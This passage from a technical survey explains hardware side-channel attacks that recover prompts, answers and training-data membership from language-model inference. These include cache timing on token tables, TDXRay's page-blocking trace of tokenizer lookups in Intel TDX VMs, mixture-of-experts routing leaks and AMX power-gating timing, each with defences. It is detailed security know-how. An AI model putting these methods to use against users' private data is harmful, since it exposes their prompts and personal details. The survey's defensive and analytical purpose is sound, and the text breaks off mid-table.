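| Embedding lookup on the processor | required | required | not required |
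| SMT | not required | not required | required |
| Measurements of the victim's own process beforehand | not required | not required | required |

Weiss and colleagues present their attack as more universal than the earlier two, and describe shared model data as a special configuration. They also argue that the embedding leak disappears when a model fits entirely in GPU memory. This is hard to reconcile with the framework tests by Gao and colleagues, whose attack worked on nine of ten programs with a GPU and default settings. The newer attack does work when the model's data is private, but the spy must run on the same processor core as the victim and study the particular process it wants to attack.

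That study, called profiling, takes fairly little time. The spy sends its own prompts to the model, reads the answers, and measures the cache as they arrive. Ollama, a popular program for serving local models, accepts prompts from any other program on the machine by default. In a test with Phi-3-mini, the spy asked the model to repeat chosen sequences of ten tokens and reached a success rate above 55% with 250 prompts in about 6 minutes. With ordinary questions, which would look less suspicious, it needed about 7,650 prompts and 3 hours to reach 53%. Training the language models took longer, up to 6 hours for the one that reconstructs openings and 4 days for the other, but the attacker can do this on a different computer.

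All three attacks also need a malicious program on the victim's machine. If that program runs under the same user account as the model, it may have easier options, such as reading saved conversations from the disk. The side channel is more useful when the operating system blocks those options, for example because the program and the model run under different accounts on a shared server.

### Defences for the two tables

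Moving the embedding table to a GPU keeps its rows out of the processor's cache, which would stop both 2025 attacks but not the attack on the text table. Running a model on a GPU doesn't necessarily move the embedding table there. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists one setting for how many layers to store on the GPU, which is automatic by default, and another for where to put individual parts of the model. The second might let a user move the embedding table, but neither 2025 study tested this.

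GPUs can also leak data directly, without the attacker having to infer it from timing. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, described a vulnerability in Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination GPUs that let one program read data another had left in a fast area of GPU memory. The company used it to follow another user's conversation with a language model.

Loading the model into private memory removes the sharing that Flush+Reload needs. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp lists options that load a model without mapping the file. Gao and colleagues found that turning off mapping made loading 17% slower, and that running two or more copies of the model took nearly 32% more memory. Someone who runs a single copy and rarely restarts it would lose very little. The operator must also turn off page deduplication, since an attacker could otherwise download the same public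 model and wait for the operating system to merge the two copies.

An attacker could then try Prime+Probe on the embedding table, but the long rows would make this difficult. In the example above, each row fills 128 consecutive cache lines, so reading any row touches each of the 64 sets in the innermost cache exactly twice, whatever its token. The larger last-level cache might still show differences, though Gao and colleagues expect many rows to share each set there. They suggest that a language model might resolve the ambiguity, and Weiss and colleagues later used one this way for the text table.

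Disabling SMT stops the spy from sharing the victim's innermost cache, which blocks the attack on the text table. Weiss and colleagues tried the last-level cache instead and found it too large to check during the brief conversion. Disabling SMT does not stop the embedding-table attacks, because they work across cores. The 25% to 35% performance loss mentioned earlier comes from a 2019 article, not from tests of language models, and could be smaller for someone whose GPU does most of the computation.

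Restarting the model's software changes where the text table lies in memory, which makes old profiles useless, but Weiss and colleagues warn that the spy can profile the new process. Profiling takes 6 minutes, so a daily restart would give little protection. The attacker could also save the measurements and train the language models after the restart. More frequent restarts would leave less time for the attack, but users would have to wait for the model to load each time. A password on the local interface might be more useful because it would keep the spy from sending its own prompts, though Weiss and colleagues did not test this.

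Shuffling the text table while the software runs invalidates existing profiles, as a restart does, but without reloading the model. The software would have to shuffle often, since a new profile stays valid until the next shuffle. With 32-byte entries, Llama 3's table is only about 4 megabytes, so moving the entries should take little time. Finding them afterwards is harder. If the software keeps an index of their new positions, looking up a token in the index creates another address that depends on the token.

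Adiletta and Sunar suggest reading random embedding rows as decoys. The software would have to read the decoys together with the real row, because decoys read at random moments would resemble the false hits that Gao and colleagues remove by timing. Adiletta and Sunar also suggest making every lookup access memory in the same way, as constant-time code does, but they did not measure how much this would slow the model.

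## Prompts read from encrypted virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines are supposed to keep customers' data private even from the cloud operator. The operator controls the whole machine, unlike the spy programs that read tokens from a shared cache, which were ordinary software. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious operator could still recover the prompts sent to a language model inside a confidential virtual machine, after observing each prompt only once.

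The attack targeted Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Cloud all use TDX, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature*.

### What TDX encrypts and what it leaves shared

TDX gives each protected virtual machine, or guest, its own encryption key. The memory controller, which moves data between the processor and the memory chips, uses this key to encrypt the guest's private memory. If the host tries to read that memory, the controller returns only zeros. According to Intel's *SoC Memory Protection* (2026), the hardware can also store a 28-bit check value with each cache line to detect tampering.

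The host still has to schedule its guests and give them memory. To make this safe, Intel places a trusted program called the TDX module between the host and the guest. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes how the module runs in a special processor mode and keeps the host and guest separate. The module keeps the tables that map the guest's memory to physical addresses. The host can't edit these tables, but it can request changes through the module.

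This encryption protects data in the memory chips, but the processor has to work on decrypted data. The guest and host share the processor's caches, internal connections and memory controllers. The host can't read a guest's cache line directly, but it can measure what happens when its own reads conflict with that line. Intel's threat model makes software developers responsible for handling such side channels.

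### Four signals visible to the host

Hornetz and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls all the host's software but can't touch the hardware or induce faults in it. They found four signals that such an attacker can use.

The first, SEPTrace, reveals which page of memory the guest is using. The TDX module lets the host temporarily block part of a guest's memory, for example while moving the guest to another server. When the guest tries to access a blocked page, it stops and the host learns which one. If the host leaves only one page unblocked at a time, it gets an ordered list of the pages the guest uses, much like the list an untrusted operating system can collect from an enclave.

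Load+Probe reveals whether the guest has used a particular cache line. The host times a read of the line's physical address and ignores the zeros it gets back. The read takes about 350 cycles if the guest hasn't used the line. On one processor, it took over 150 cycles longer if the guest had read the line, and longer still if the guest had written to it. The read is slower because the cache can't hold the same physical address under two encryption keys at once, so the processor must first evict the guest's copy. In Flush+Reload, by contrast, a fast read means that the victim used the line.

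TSX-Probe detects the same conflict without a clock. Intel's TSX feature groups memory accesses into a transaction that either takes effect as a whole or fails. When the host reads the guest's address inside a transaction, the transaction fails if the core's innermost cache holds the guest's copy. The host must run this test on the same core as the guest, but it can do so while the guest is stopped.

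MWAIT-Probe detects when a guest accesses memory. The `mwait` instruction lets an idle core sleep until a program accesses a chosen memory location. The researchers found that a guest's access to its own encrypted memory also wakes the core, so the host can start another measurement at that moment.

In its security review of TDX, Google (2023) had already identified page blocking and `mwait` as possible leaks, but had no TDX hardware to test them on. Hornetz and colleagues compared the three cache-line signals on an old version of AES that leaks through table lookups. In each test, they tried to recover part of the key's first byte, using a fixed number of encryptions for each value of a chosen input byte.

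| Signal | What the host learns | Unit of memory | Success in the AES test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | which page the guest uses | 4,096 bytes or 2 megabytes | not tested separately |
| Load+Probe, with a clock | whether the guest read or wrote a line | 64 bytes | 99.4% with 2,000 encryptions |
| TSX-Probe | whether the innermost cache holds the guest's line | 64 bytes | 100% with 100 encryptions |
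| MWAIT-Probe | when the guest accesses a line | 64 bytes | 97.7% with 5,000 encryptions |

### Combining pages and cache lines

Page accesses are easy to record but too coarse to identify a token. In the Llama 3.2 test, the tokenizer's table had 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page. A cache line usually narrows this to one or two tokens, but the host must check the line before other data pushes it out of the cache. TDXRay, the researchers' tracing tool, uses page blocking to stop the guest at the right time for this check.

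For each page it monitors, the tool needs a second page that the guest always uses soon afterwards, called the synchronization page. It then works as follows:

1. Block the target page and let the guest run.
2. When the guest tries to use the target page, record which page it is. Unblock it, block the synchronization page and resume the guest.
3. When the guest reaches the synchronization page, it stops again. Check which of the target page's 64 cache lines are in the cache.
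4. Unblock the synchronization page, block the target page again and continue.

The result is a list of pages in the order the guest visited them, with the lines it used in each. Hornetz and colleagues' project page says TDXRay combines all four signals, but the paper says the tool doesn't support MWAIT-Probe. By default, it combines page blocking with TSX-Probe.

The host can also get a detailed trace by single-stepping, which means pausing the guest after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this, but *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) bypassed it with over 99.99% accuracy. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. TDXRay is much faster because it lets the guest run normally between page accesses.

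### Following two words through the hash table

A tokenizer turns text into token numbers by looking up pieces of the text in a hash table. A hash function assigns each piece to a bucket, a short list of entries that each hold a piece of text and its token number. The tokenizer checks the entries one at a time until it finds a match.

Suppose a user types "Hello World". The tokenizer splits this into "Hello" and "_World", where the underscore stands for the space. The hash function maps "Hello" to bucket 2,813, where it is the second entry, after "PAINT". It maps "_World" to bucket 3,642, where the software passes "_Gener" and "thereum" before finding a match. The entries in a bucket usually lie on different pages, so the host sees a separate page access for each entry the software checks.

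| Page access | Entries that fit the cache lines used (with bucket) | Entry identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAINT (2,813) | PAINT |
| 2 | Hello (2,813), fection (1,712) | Hello |
| synchronization page | | end of the first lookup |
| 3 | _Gener (3,642), ledge (5,214) | _Gener |
| 4 | thereum (3,642) | thereum |
| 5 | _World (3,642), PE (6,324) | _World |
| synchronization page | | end of the second lookup |

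The hash function is public, so the host can work out every entry's bucket in advance. The second access fits two entries, but the host already knows from "PAINT" that the software is searching bucket 2,813, so the entry must be "Hello". A successful search stops at the matching entry, so the last entry in each lookup is the token.

The method is less certain when the first entry in a bucket matches, because the host has no other entries to confirm the bucket. If several entries fit, the researchers choose the one nearest the start of the page, which is usually right.

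The tokenizer also looks up many pieces that are not tokens. For each of these, it searches the whole bucket without finding a match, and the host wrongly records the last entry as a token. If a prompt begins with "Please", the tokenizer tries fragments such as "lea" and "leas" while working out how to split the word. But once it has chosen the final pieces, it looks them up in order, so the trace contains the prompt as a readable stretch of text surrounded by fragments.

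Encrypting the GPU's memory doesn't prevent this leak, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU before the GPU receives anything. Wang and Oswald note that most protected GPU designs also rely on a protected environment on the CPU, where the GPU's drivers run. Hornetz and colleagues ran the whole model on the CPU and did not test a protected GPU, but the lookups they exploited would be the same with one. The tokenizer can be moved to the GPU, but *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 631.7-fold slowdown from doing so, because each step in splitting a word depends on the one before and GPUs handle sequential work poorly.

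The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Companies often build private models from public ones and keep the public vocabulary, which leaves their users exposed even if the weights are secret. The attack would not work as described on a model with an entirely private vocabulary.

### Finding the table in memory

Before reading a prompt, the host must find the table's entries in physical memory. The virtual machine scatters its pages unpredictably, but each entry keeps its position within its page. The host can therefore work out from the software which tokens share a page, then locate one token from each of the 2,175 pages.

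To find the page that the guest uses for a given token, the attacker sends their own prompts and records which pages the guest accesses. One prompt repeats the token about ten times, another repeats it twice as many times, and a third repeats a different token. The right page should appear about twice as often for the second prompt as for the first, and not at all for the third. Usually about three pages pass this test, and the order of accesses shows which one is correct.

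Each page needs about two new prompts because the attacker can reuse one of the three for the next page. The search took more than 4,000 prompts and about six hours, at roughly 10 seconds per page, and located the pages with almost perfect accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that testing 50 tokens in each prompt would reduce the total to about 120 prompts. The layout stays the same until the model's software restarts, so one search can cover any number of victims. After the search, the attacker needs only one trace per victim prompt.

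Some tokenizers use a new random hash function each time they start. Hornetz and colleagues say this would force an attacker to recover the random choice, but they don't consider it a complete defence. Lee, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can locate the entries anyway by sending chosen prompts. However, the search in *TDXRay* relied on a predictable layout within each page. If randomization removed that pattern, the attacker might have to locate all 128,256 tokens separately, which would take about 15 days at 10 seconds each. Testing many tokens per prompt would shorten this considerably, so the defence would mainly delay the attacker.

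### How much of the prompts came back

Hornetz and colleagues tested the prompt attack on an Intel Xeon 6736P, using llama.cpp and small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. They first tried to recover 500 single-sentence questions from a public dataset. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, picked out the prompt from the surrounding fragments. The researchers then measured character similarity, much as *I Know What You Said* did for local models.

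In a second test, each prompt contained an invented person's name, address, US Social Security number and credit card details. The researchers searched the raw trace for exact copies of each item, without using a language model to clean it up. In both tests, they assumed that the attacker had already located the table.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 500 questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
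| Questions recovered exactly | 287 | 316 |
| Questions less than 50% similar | 26 | 14 |
| Average tokenization time under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |
| Social Security numbers recovered exactly | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all exact | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The second test is more convincing. GPT-5-nano might have corrected a misspelt word in an ordinary question, but nothing in the second test could fill in a missing digit of a card number. Requiring an exact match is also much stricter than using the semantic scores applied to the attacks on local models. It even rejects some results with harmless errors, such as addresses recovered from Llama 3.2, in which the full stop after "Ave" often became a slash.

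The tests were still easier than an attack on a busy service. The guest had one virtual processor and ran a program written for the experiment, and the researchers fixed the processor's clock frequency. A commercial server might process many prompts at once, which would mix their lookups together, but Hornetz and colleagues did not test this. They expect, but did not test, that a host could recover the model's answers in a similar way when the software converts tokens back into text.

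The researchers tested the underlying signals on three generations of Intel server processors and found all three affected: the Xeon Silver 4510, the Xeon Gold 6526Y and the Xeon 6736P.

### Detecting the host from inside the guest

Monitoring a guest this closely causes extra page faults and cache misses. The processor's performance counters record these, so a program inside the guest could compare the counts with their normal levels and raise an alarm. The host can't easily interfere, because the TDX module prevents it from intercepting the guest's use of the counters, according to an Intel white paper.

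An alarm might come too late for the first victim, since the host needs only one trace and can collect it in a fraction of a second. An alarm would be more useful during the search for the table, which takes hours and slows the model about tenfold. If the guest stopped accepting prompts then, the host might never learn where the table's entries are. But a faster search would give the guest less time to notice, and legitimate operations such as moving a guest between servers could cause false alarms. MWAIT-Probe is also harder to detect because it causes no page faults.

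Using the counters may also mean giving up protection against single-stepping. In *Intel TDX Module ABI*, a set of independent notes on Intel's interface, ksayid says a guest can't use this protection and performance monitoring together. The likely reason is that the protection uses the same counters to check how many instructions the guest has run. An owner who wants to detect TDXRay might therefore have to leave the guest open to single-stepping, a slower attack.

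### Adding the key to the cache tag

The conflict behind Load+Probe and TSX-Probe arises because a cache tags each line using only its physical address. If the tag also identified the encryption key, the host's and guest's versions of a line could coexist. The host's read would no longer evict the guest's copy, which would remove the delay and the failed transaction. Another option is to make every host read of guest memory behave like a cache miss or cause a fault.

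Both changes need new processors, so Hornetz and colleagues could not test them. Key-aware tags would still leave page accesses visible, and knowing which of 2,175 pages holds a token provides about 11 of the 17 bits needed to identify it. In *Detokenization Leaks*, the Prime+Probe attack on the text table, each cache set provided only 6 bits, but a language model still recovered the gist of many answers. An attacker with only page accesses could therefore probably recover much of a prompt. Prime+Probe would also remain possible, because the guest and host would still compete for cache space.

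Intel could hide the page accesses by letting guests forbid the host from blocking some or all of their memory, but TDX currently has no such setting. Many guests could use this setting because they never need to move between servers. Intel (2026) still lists functions for splitting, merging and unblocking pages in its TDX module specification. Even without these functions, the host would see some memory activity. *SparSEEty* points out that a host can observe when it allocates new pages to a guest, which disk sectors the guest reads, and where in memory the data goes.

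### Responses from Intel and cloud providers

The researchers informed Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. In *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement published on 2 April, Intel says developers can prevent this type of attack in software by following its guidance on side channels. For a language model, this means replacing the tokenizer's hash table with a data-oblivious one. Intel doesn't promise a hardware fix in the announcement.

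AMD took a similar position on its own confidential virtual machines, although the researchers had tested only Intel's. In its bulletin *TDXRay*, published on 12 May 2026, AMD describes the techniques as known behaviour outside its threat model and recommends constant-time code. It says the paper reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD products, but lists several series of its EPYC server processors as affected.

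In a 27 May 2026 post quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *TDXray (side-channel research)*, Google, which employs several of the researchers, cited the work as a reason not to rely on protected hardware alone. The other AI and cloud companies don't appear to have responded publicly.

Intel is making TDX more central to its products and has announced that it will phase out SGX, its older enclave technology, after its upcoming Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon processors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add protected connections to other devices, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and better ways for customers to verify their virtual machines. These additions would not stop the host from sharing a cache with its guests.

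## Private data revealed by which parts of a network run

A data-oblivious tokenizer would hide the lookups that TDXRay exploited, but the network itself may still use different weights for different tokens. Mixtures of experts and networks with early exits use conditional computation, which means they run only the parts needed for a given input. This saves a lot of arithmetic but loses the regularity that protects dense multiplication.

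### Two tokens and four experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores. In this example, the layer has four experts and runs two per token, and the text contains the tokens "chest" and "pain".

| Token | Score, expert 1 | Score, expert 2 | Score, expert 3 | Score, expert 4 | Experts that run |
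|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 and 3 |
| pain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 and 4 |
| Tokens per expert | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The layer then combines the outputs of the chosen experts. If *u* is the list of numbers that represents the token at this point, *e*ᵢ(*u*) is the output of expert *i* and *s*ᵢ is its score, the result is

*h* = *u* + Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ(*u*), with *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ),

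where both sums cover only the chosen experts. For "chest", expert 1 gets a weight of 0.55 and expert 3 gets 0.45. An observer needs neither the scores nor these weights, because the choice of experts already depends on the token.

How much the observer learns depends on the phase of inference. During decode, the model handles one token at a time, so the observer may see experts 1 and 3 run, followed by experts 1 and 4. During prefill, the software usually gathers all the tokens for expert 1, runs that expert once on the group, and moves on to expert 2. The observer then learns only the totals in the last row of the table. From these, the observer can tell that both tokens used expert 1 and neither used expert 2, but not which token used expert 3.

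Real models offer far more combinations. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a Chinese open-weight model, chooses six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, which allows about 75 million selections in a single layer. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's choices reflect the meaning of a prompt. Prompts about the common cold and haemophilia gave significantly different totals for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, gave significantly different totals for only 85.

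### Four ways to observe the experts

Ding and colleagues then tried to observe these choices from another program on the same hardware. On an AMD processor, they assumed the attacker shares a core with the victim. On an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, the attacker can read performance counters, which record how the chip is being used. The researchers did this with NVIDIA's profiling tool and report that they did not need administrator rights, although operators can restrict access to the counters.

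| Channel | Hardware | What the attacker learns | Agreement with the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache occupancy | CPU | tokens per expert | correlation of 0.901 |
| Pageout+Reload | CPU | experts used for each token | 99.2% of experts correct |
| Performance counters | GPU | tokens per expert | correlation of 0.993 |
| TLB Evict+Reload | GPU | experts used for each token | 94.3% of experts correct |

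The cache-occupancy attack measures how long each expert runs, which is proportional to the number of tokens it handles. The attacker repeatedly loads their own instructions into the core's innermost cache and times the loads. Each expert performs three matrix multiplications. Setting up each one takes many different instructions, which push the attacker's instructions out of the cache and make the next loads slower. The multiplication itself repeats a short loop, which pushes out fewer of them. Each expert thus produces three peaks in load time, and the attacker measures the time between groups of peaks to estimate how long each expert ran. This method missed about 2% of the peaks, so the researchers also monitored the second-level cache.

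Pageout+Reload works like Flush+Reload, but on pages of memory instead of cache lines. An expert in DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 8.65 million weights, too many to fit in the core's caches, so after the model produces a token, the caches reveal only the last expert that ran. The attacker asks the operating system to move the first page of every expert out of memory, waits for the model to produce one token, and times how long each page takes to read. The pages that load quickly belong to the experts the model has just used.

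On a GPU, an expert that processes more tokens uses more threads, and the performance counters record how many. The counters also show which program launched the work, so an attacker can separate the victim's work from that of other users. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu et al., 2026) uses similar thread counts for safety auditing, to flag harmful prompts without reading them.

TLB Evict+Reload uses the TLB, the GPU's store of recent address translations. Each entry covers a 32-megabyte region, and each expert spans two regions that it shares with its neighbours, so if experts 60 and 62 run, expert 61 appears to have run as well. This overlap causes many of the errors.

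Pageout+Reload and TLB Evict+Reload measure how long it takes to read the experts' own data, so the attacker and victim apparently need to share one loaded copy of the model. This is a much stronger assumption than sharing a software library, which is how Ding and colleagues describe the setup. The attacker must also stay synchronized with the victim, resetting the pages or translations before every token.

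### From expert choices to illnesses and answers

To learn how the choice of experts relates to the text, the attacker runs a copy of the model on known text and uses ordinary software to record which experts it uses. This takes about an hour for 10,000 prompts. Ding and colleagues used such records to train a classifier that identifies which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health prompt mentions. A random guess would be right 0.86% of the time.

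| Type of prompt | DeepSeek-V2 Lite (64 experts) | Qwen1.5-MoE (60 experts) | TinyMixtral (4 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, known template | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Unfamiliar template | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Short free text | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Long free text | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

Models with many small experts leaked much more than TinyMixtral, whose experts are fewer and less specialised. The type of prompt also affected how much leaked. In a fixed template, most words stay the same, so a change in the totals is likely to come from the illness or another personal detail.

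The figures in the table come from exact software records. *MoEcho* prominently reports 99.8% accuracy on both the processor and the GPU when side-channel measurements replaced those records for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. That result applies only to short prompts in a known template. On free text, side-channel measurements would probably give no better accuracy than the exact records did, which was 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones.

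The second task was to reconstruct the model's answers, one token at a time. With exact records, a simple statistical classifier recovered 91.5% to 93.6% of the tokens, depending on the subject. On the set of general prompts, it recovered 92.8% from Pageout+Reload measurements and 82.5% from TLB Evict+Reload. Many errors were harmless, such as "home" for "house", but others changed facts, such as the year 1999 becoming 1989 in an answer about NVIDIA.

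The attacker also needs training text that covers the right vocabulary. A classifier trained on text about one subject recovered only 67.8% to 86.3% of tokens from text about another, because some of the vocabulary was missing from its training data. Training on all three subjects brought accuracy back above 91%, but collecting the data took 193 hours.

Expert choices can also reveal information about people in pictures. Using exact records of these choices from a model that accepts images, a classifier picked the right celebrity out of 300 for 25.0% of photographs, compared with 0.33% for a random guess. It also answered yes-or-no questions about the faces with 85.34% accuracy on average, but this figure is harder to interpret because always answering "no" would score well on rare features such as baldness.

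### Decoding a complete routing trace

An attacker must obtain a record of the expert choices, called a routing trace, before decoding it into text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied only the decoding and assumed that the attacker already has a trace covering every token in every layer.

Their target was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that chooses four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to make that choice in one layer, so a complete trace could carry at most

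24 × log₂ 35,960 ≈ 363 bits per token.

Identifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes about 18 bits. Real traces carry much less information than the maximum because some selections are far more common than others, and the choice in one layer partly predicts the choice in the next. Accounting only for the uneven frequency of selections, Nuriyev and Kulp estimate an upper limit of 206 bits. Even if much of that information is repeated between layers, a trace could still carry more than the 18 bits needed.

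Researchers ran a mixture-of-experts model on 100 million tokens of web text, recorded which experts the router chose for each token, and trained two decoders to recover the text from those choices. On new text, a small network that decoded each token from its experts alone identified 63.1% of tokens, and a larger network that decoded 32 tokens together identified 91.2%. The larger network has an advantage because the router's scores depend on the surrounding text, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. It can also use grammar and context to choose between likely words.

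The newer decoder and the one in *MoEcho* both recovered over 90% of tokens, but these results don't show which is better. The two studies used different models, and *MoEcho* decoded answers on known subjects, which have far fewer distinct tokens than web text.

The newer decoder needs to know which experts were used for each token, but the cache-occupancy and performance-counter attacks give only totals for a whole prompt. The other two channels in *MoEcho* separate the tokens, but only while the model generates its answer. Their measurements would contain errors, and Nuriyev and Kulp imitated such errors by replacing some of the experts at random. Accuracy fell as they replaced more, but the decoder still recovered some text.

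Nuriyev and Kulp suggest several ways to obtain a trace, including logs, emissions and power use. If a data centre puts each expert on a separate GPU, an attacker might only need to see which GPU is busy. A company that runs some of a model's layers for someone else could also record the router's choices, but it would already have the numbers the router uses to make them. The trace is therefore more useful to an outsider who can see the choices but not those numbers. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test any of these methods. They measured their decoder's accuracy only on 32-token passages, with choices from all 24 layers, and didn't try it on a different model.

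### Batches mix the users' tokens

A busy service usually processes tokens from many users together, which makes a useful trace harder to obtain. During prefill, the number of tokens sent to an expert is a total across all prompts in the batch. During decode, the batch contains one new token from each user, and an observer sees the experts used for all of these tokens at once.

With 32 users and six of 64 experts per token, the expected share of experts that run is

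1 − (58/64)³² ≈ 96%,

if each token chooses its experts at random. On average, about 61 of the 64 would run at every step, so a list of active experts would reveal almost nothing about one user's token. Real choices are less even than this, and the number of tokens per expert would still vary. But an attacker would have to work out which user caused each change, and neither study tested a mixed batch.

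Ding and colleagues tested other programs running the same model at the same time. Pageout+Reload correctly identified 99.2% of experts with no such program running, 91.2% with one, and 81.4% with three. With three, the accuracy of TLB Evict+Reload fell to 68.3%. Adding more programs made little further difference because the hardware could run only three at once. Programs on other cores should not affect the cache-occupancy attack, since it measures caches that belong to a single core.

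Batching can also help an attacker. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it will process from the whole batch, so one user's tokens can affect how another's are processed. *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that Yona and colleagues exploited this by putting the attacker's and victim's queries in the same batch. Its own attack infers a binary authorization setting from the way experts run on a shared GPU, without using performance counters.

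### Skipping individual neurons

Some servers also decide whether to use each neuron's weights. A typical language-model layer expands a token's numbers into a much longer list, with one number per neuron, and multiplies that list by a second set of weights. If the model uses ReLU, most of the numbers in the list are zero, and the server can skip the weights for those inactive neurons. In the models tested in *SparSEEty*, the average neuron was active for 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens.

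The attack targets PowerInfer, a program that skips inactive neurons, running in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The malicious host blocks access to the memory pages that hold certain neurons' weights, much as TDXRay does with the tokenizer, and records which pages the virtual machine tries to read. This gives a pattern of active and inactive neurons for each token. The attacker then runs a public copy of the model on the tokens recovered so far, tries the most likely next tokens in order, and keeps the first that produces the same pattern.

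An attacker could recover prompts and answers with a BLEU score above 0.95 by monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and a perfect match scores 1. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%. If the victim had customised the public model with a private LoRA adapter, the attacker needed to monitor 400 neurons.

This attack avoids the problem of mixed batches because each user has their own virtual machine. It would also still work if the embedding table were fixed, since the leak comes from a later stage of the model. The obvious defence is to read all the weights every time, but that removes the saving PowerInfer was designed to provide.

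### Inferring training data from an idle matrix unit

The choice of experts may also reveal something about the people whose data trained a model. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) argues that fine-tuning leaves a recognisable pattern in the experts a model uses, and that an attacker can recover this pattern through ordinary queries. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu and colleagues used a hardware signal instead. They tested whether a particular record was in the training set by measuring how recently Intel's matrix unit, AMX, had been used.

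AMX powers down in stages when idle and takes time to power back up. This technique, called power gating, is common in chip design, according to a researcher quoted by NC State (2025), where most of the team works. An AMX multiplication took about 50 cycles right after the unit had been used. With longer idle times, the delay rose in steps to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles. The processor's power use fell in matching steps, from 142.08 to 138.49 watts. Unlike the timing difference in *THOR*, these steps did not depend on the numbers being multiplied.

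An attacker who runs a program on the same core can therefore time one of their own AMX multiplications to find out whether the model has used the unit recently. They can use this to test whether an example was in the training data, because networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and a network with an early exit stops sooner when it is confident. In the example below, the network has 24 layers and stops after layer 12 if its confidence is above 0.9.

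| | Record from the training set | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after layer 12 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Layers that run | 12 | 24 |
| AMX in the second half of the run | idle | in use |
| Attacker's next AMX multiplication | up to 20,000 cycles | about 50 cycles |

The attacker already has the record and submits it to the model themselves, so no other user is involved. They don't need to see the answer or its confidence score, so the attack works even though many services hide confidence scores to prevent ordinary membership tests. Some networks add empty instructions after an early exit so that every input takes the same total time. The attack still works on these networks because AMX remains idle during those instructions.

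The two main results measure different steps of the attack. The 99.72% result comes from a six-layer image classifier, trained on handwritten digits, that could stop after its second layer. It measures how often the attacker correctly identified an early exit when stopping early and running all six layers took almost the same total time, not how often they identified a training image.

The attack inferred membership with 81% accuracy on a Transformer, the type of network used in language models. It recognised 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. The researchers could detect the Transformer's early exits with 100% accuracy, so most of these errors probably arose because some new sentences are easy for the network and some training sentences remain hard, which makes confidence an imperfect guide to membership.

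An error rate of 16% is a serious problem when few of the candidate records were in the training set. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 medical records, of which 10 were in the training set. The attacker would flag about 8 of those 10, but also about 158 of the other 990. Only about 5% of the flagged records would have been in the training set.

The model was also small. Its published dimensions imply only about 9 million weights outside the embedding table, although Kalyanapu and colleagues call it a billion-parameter language model in a later article on the same work. They report a training set of 784 sentences and describe the 81% as an upper bound for their routing method and noise level. A network can memorise a set that small quite easily. A large model that has seen each sentence once among billions would probably show a much smaller difference in confidence.

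### Why the perfect routing result has narrow reach

*GATEBLEED* also reports 100% accuracy at identifying which expert a model used. The model had only two experts, and the researchers deliberately gave them different depths, with 24 layers in one and between 10 and 22 in the other. The deeper expert used AMX for longer, so the attacker only had to distinguish a long run from a short one.

| Difference in depth | Accuracy |
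|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 7 layers | 98% |
| 5 layers | 90% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

With a difference of two layers, the attacker was less accurate than a coin toss. Each model in *MoEcho* has experts of the same size, so any of its experts would keep AMX busy for about the same time. The method would therefore have no obvious way to tell which of DeepSeek-V2 Lite's 64 experts had run. This result matters for the designs that use experts of different sizes.

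Kalyanapu and colleagues also found more than a dozen places in popular machine-learning libraries where a private decision determines whether AMX runs. They acknowledge that the attack requires such code, but that finding it does not prove an attacker could exploit it.

### The cost of hiding which parts run

The researchers reported the AMX leak to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. In June 2024, Lenovo released firmware version 3.20, which addresses the most serious variants, those that rely on the deeper power-saving stages. Smaller delays from the shallower stages may remain, and owners of other manufacturers' servers would need a separate update.

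Keeping AMX in one power stage removes the signal, because the attacker's multiplication then always takes the same time. Another option is to power the unit down at every context switch, when the core switches programs.

| Defence | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
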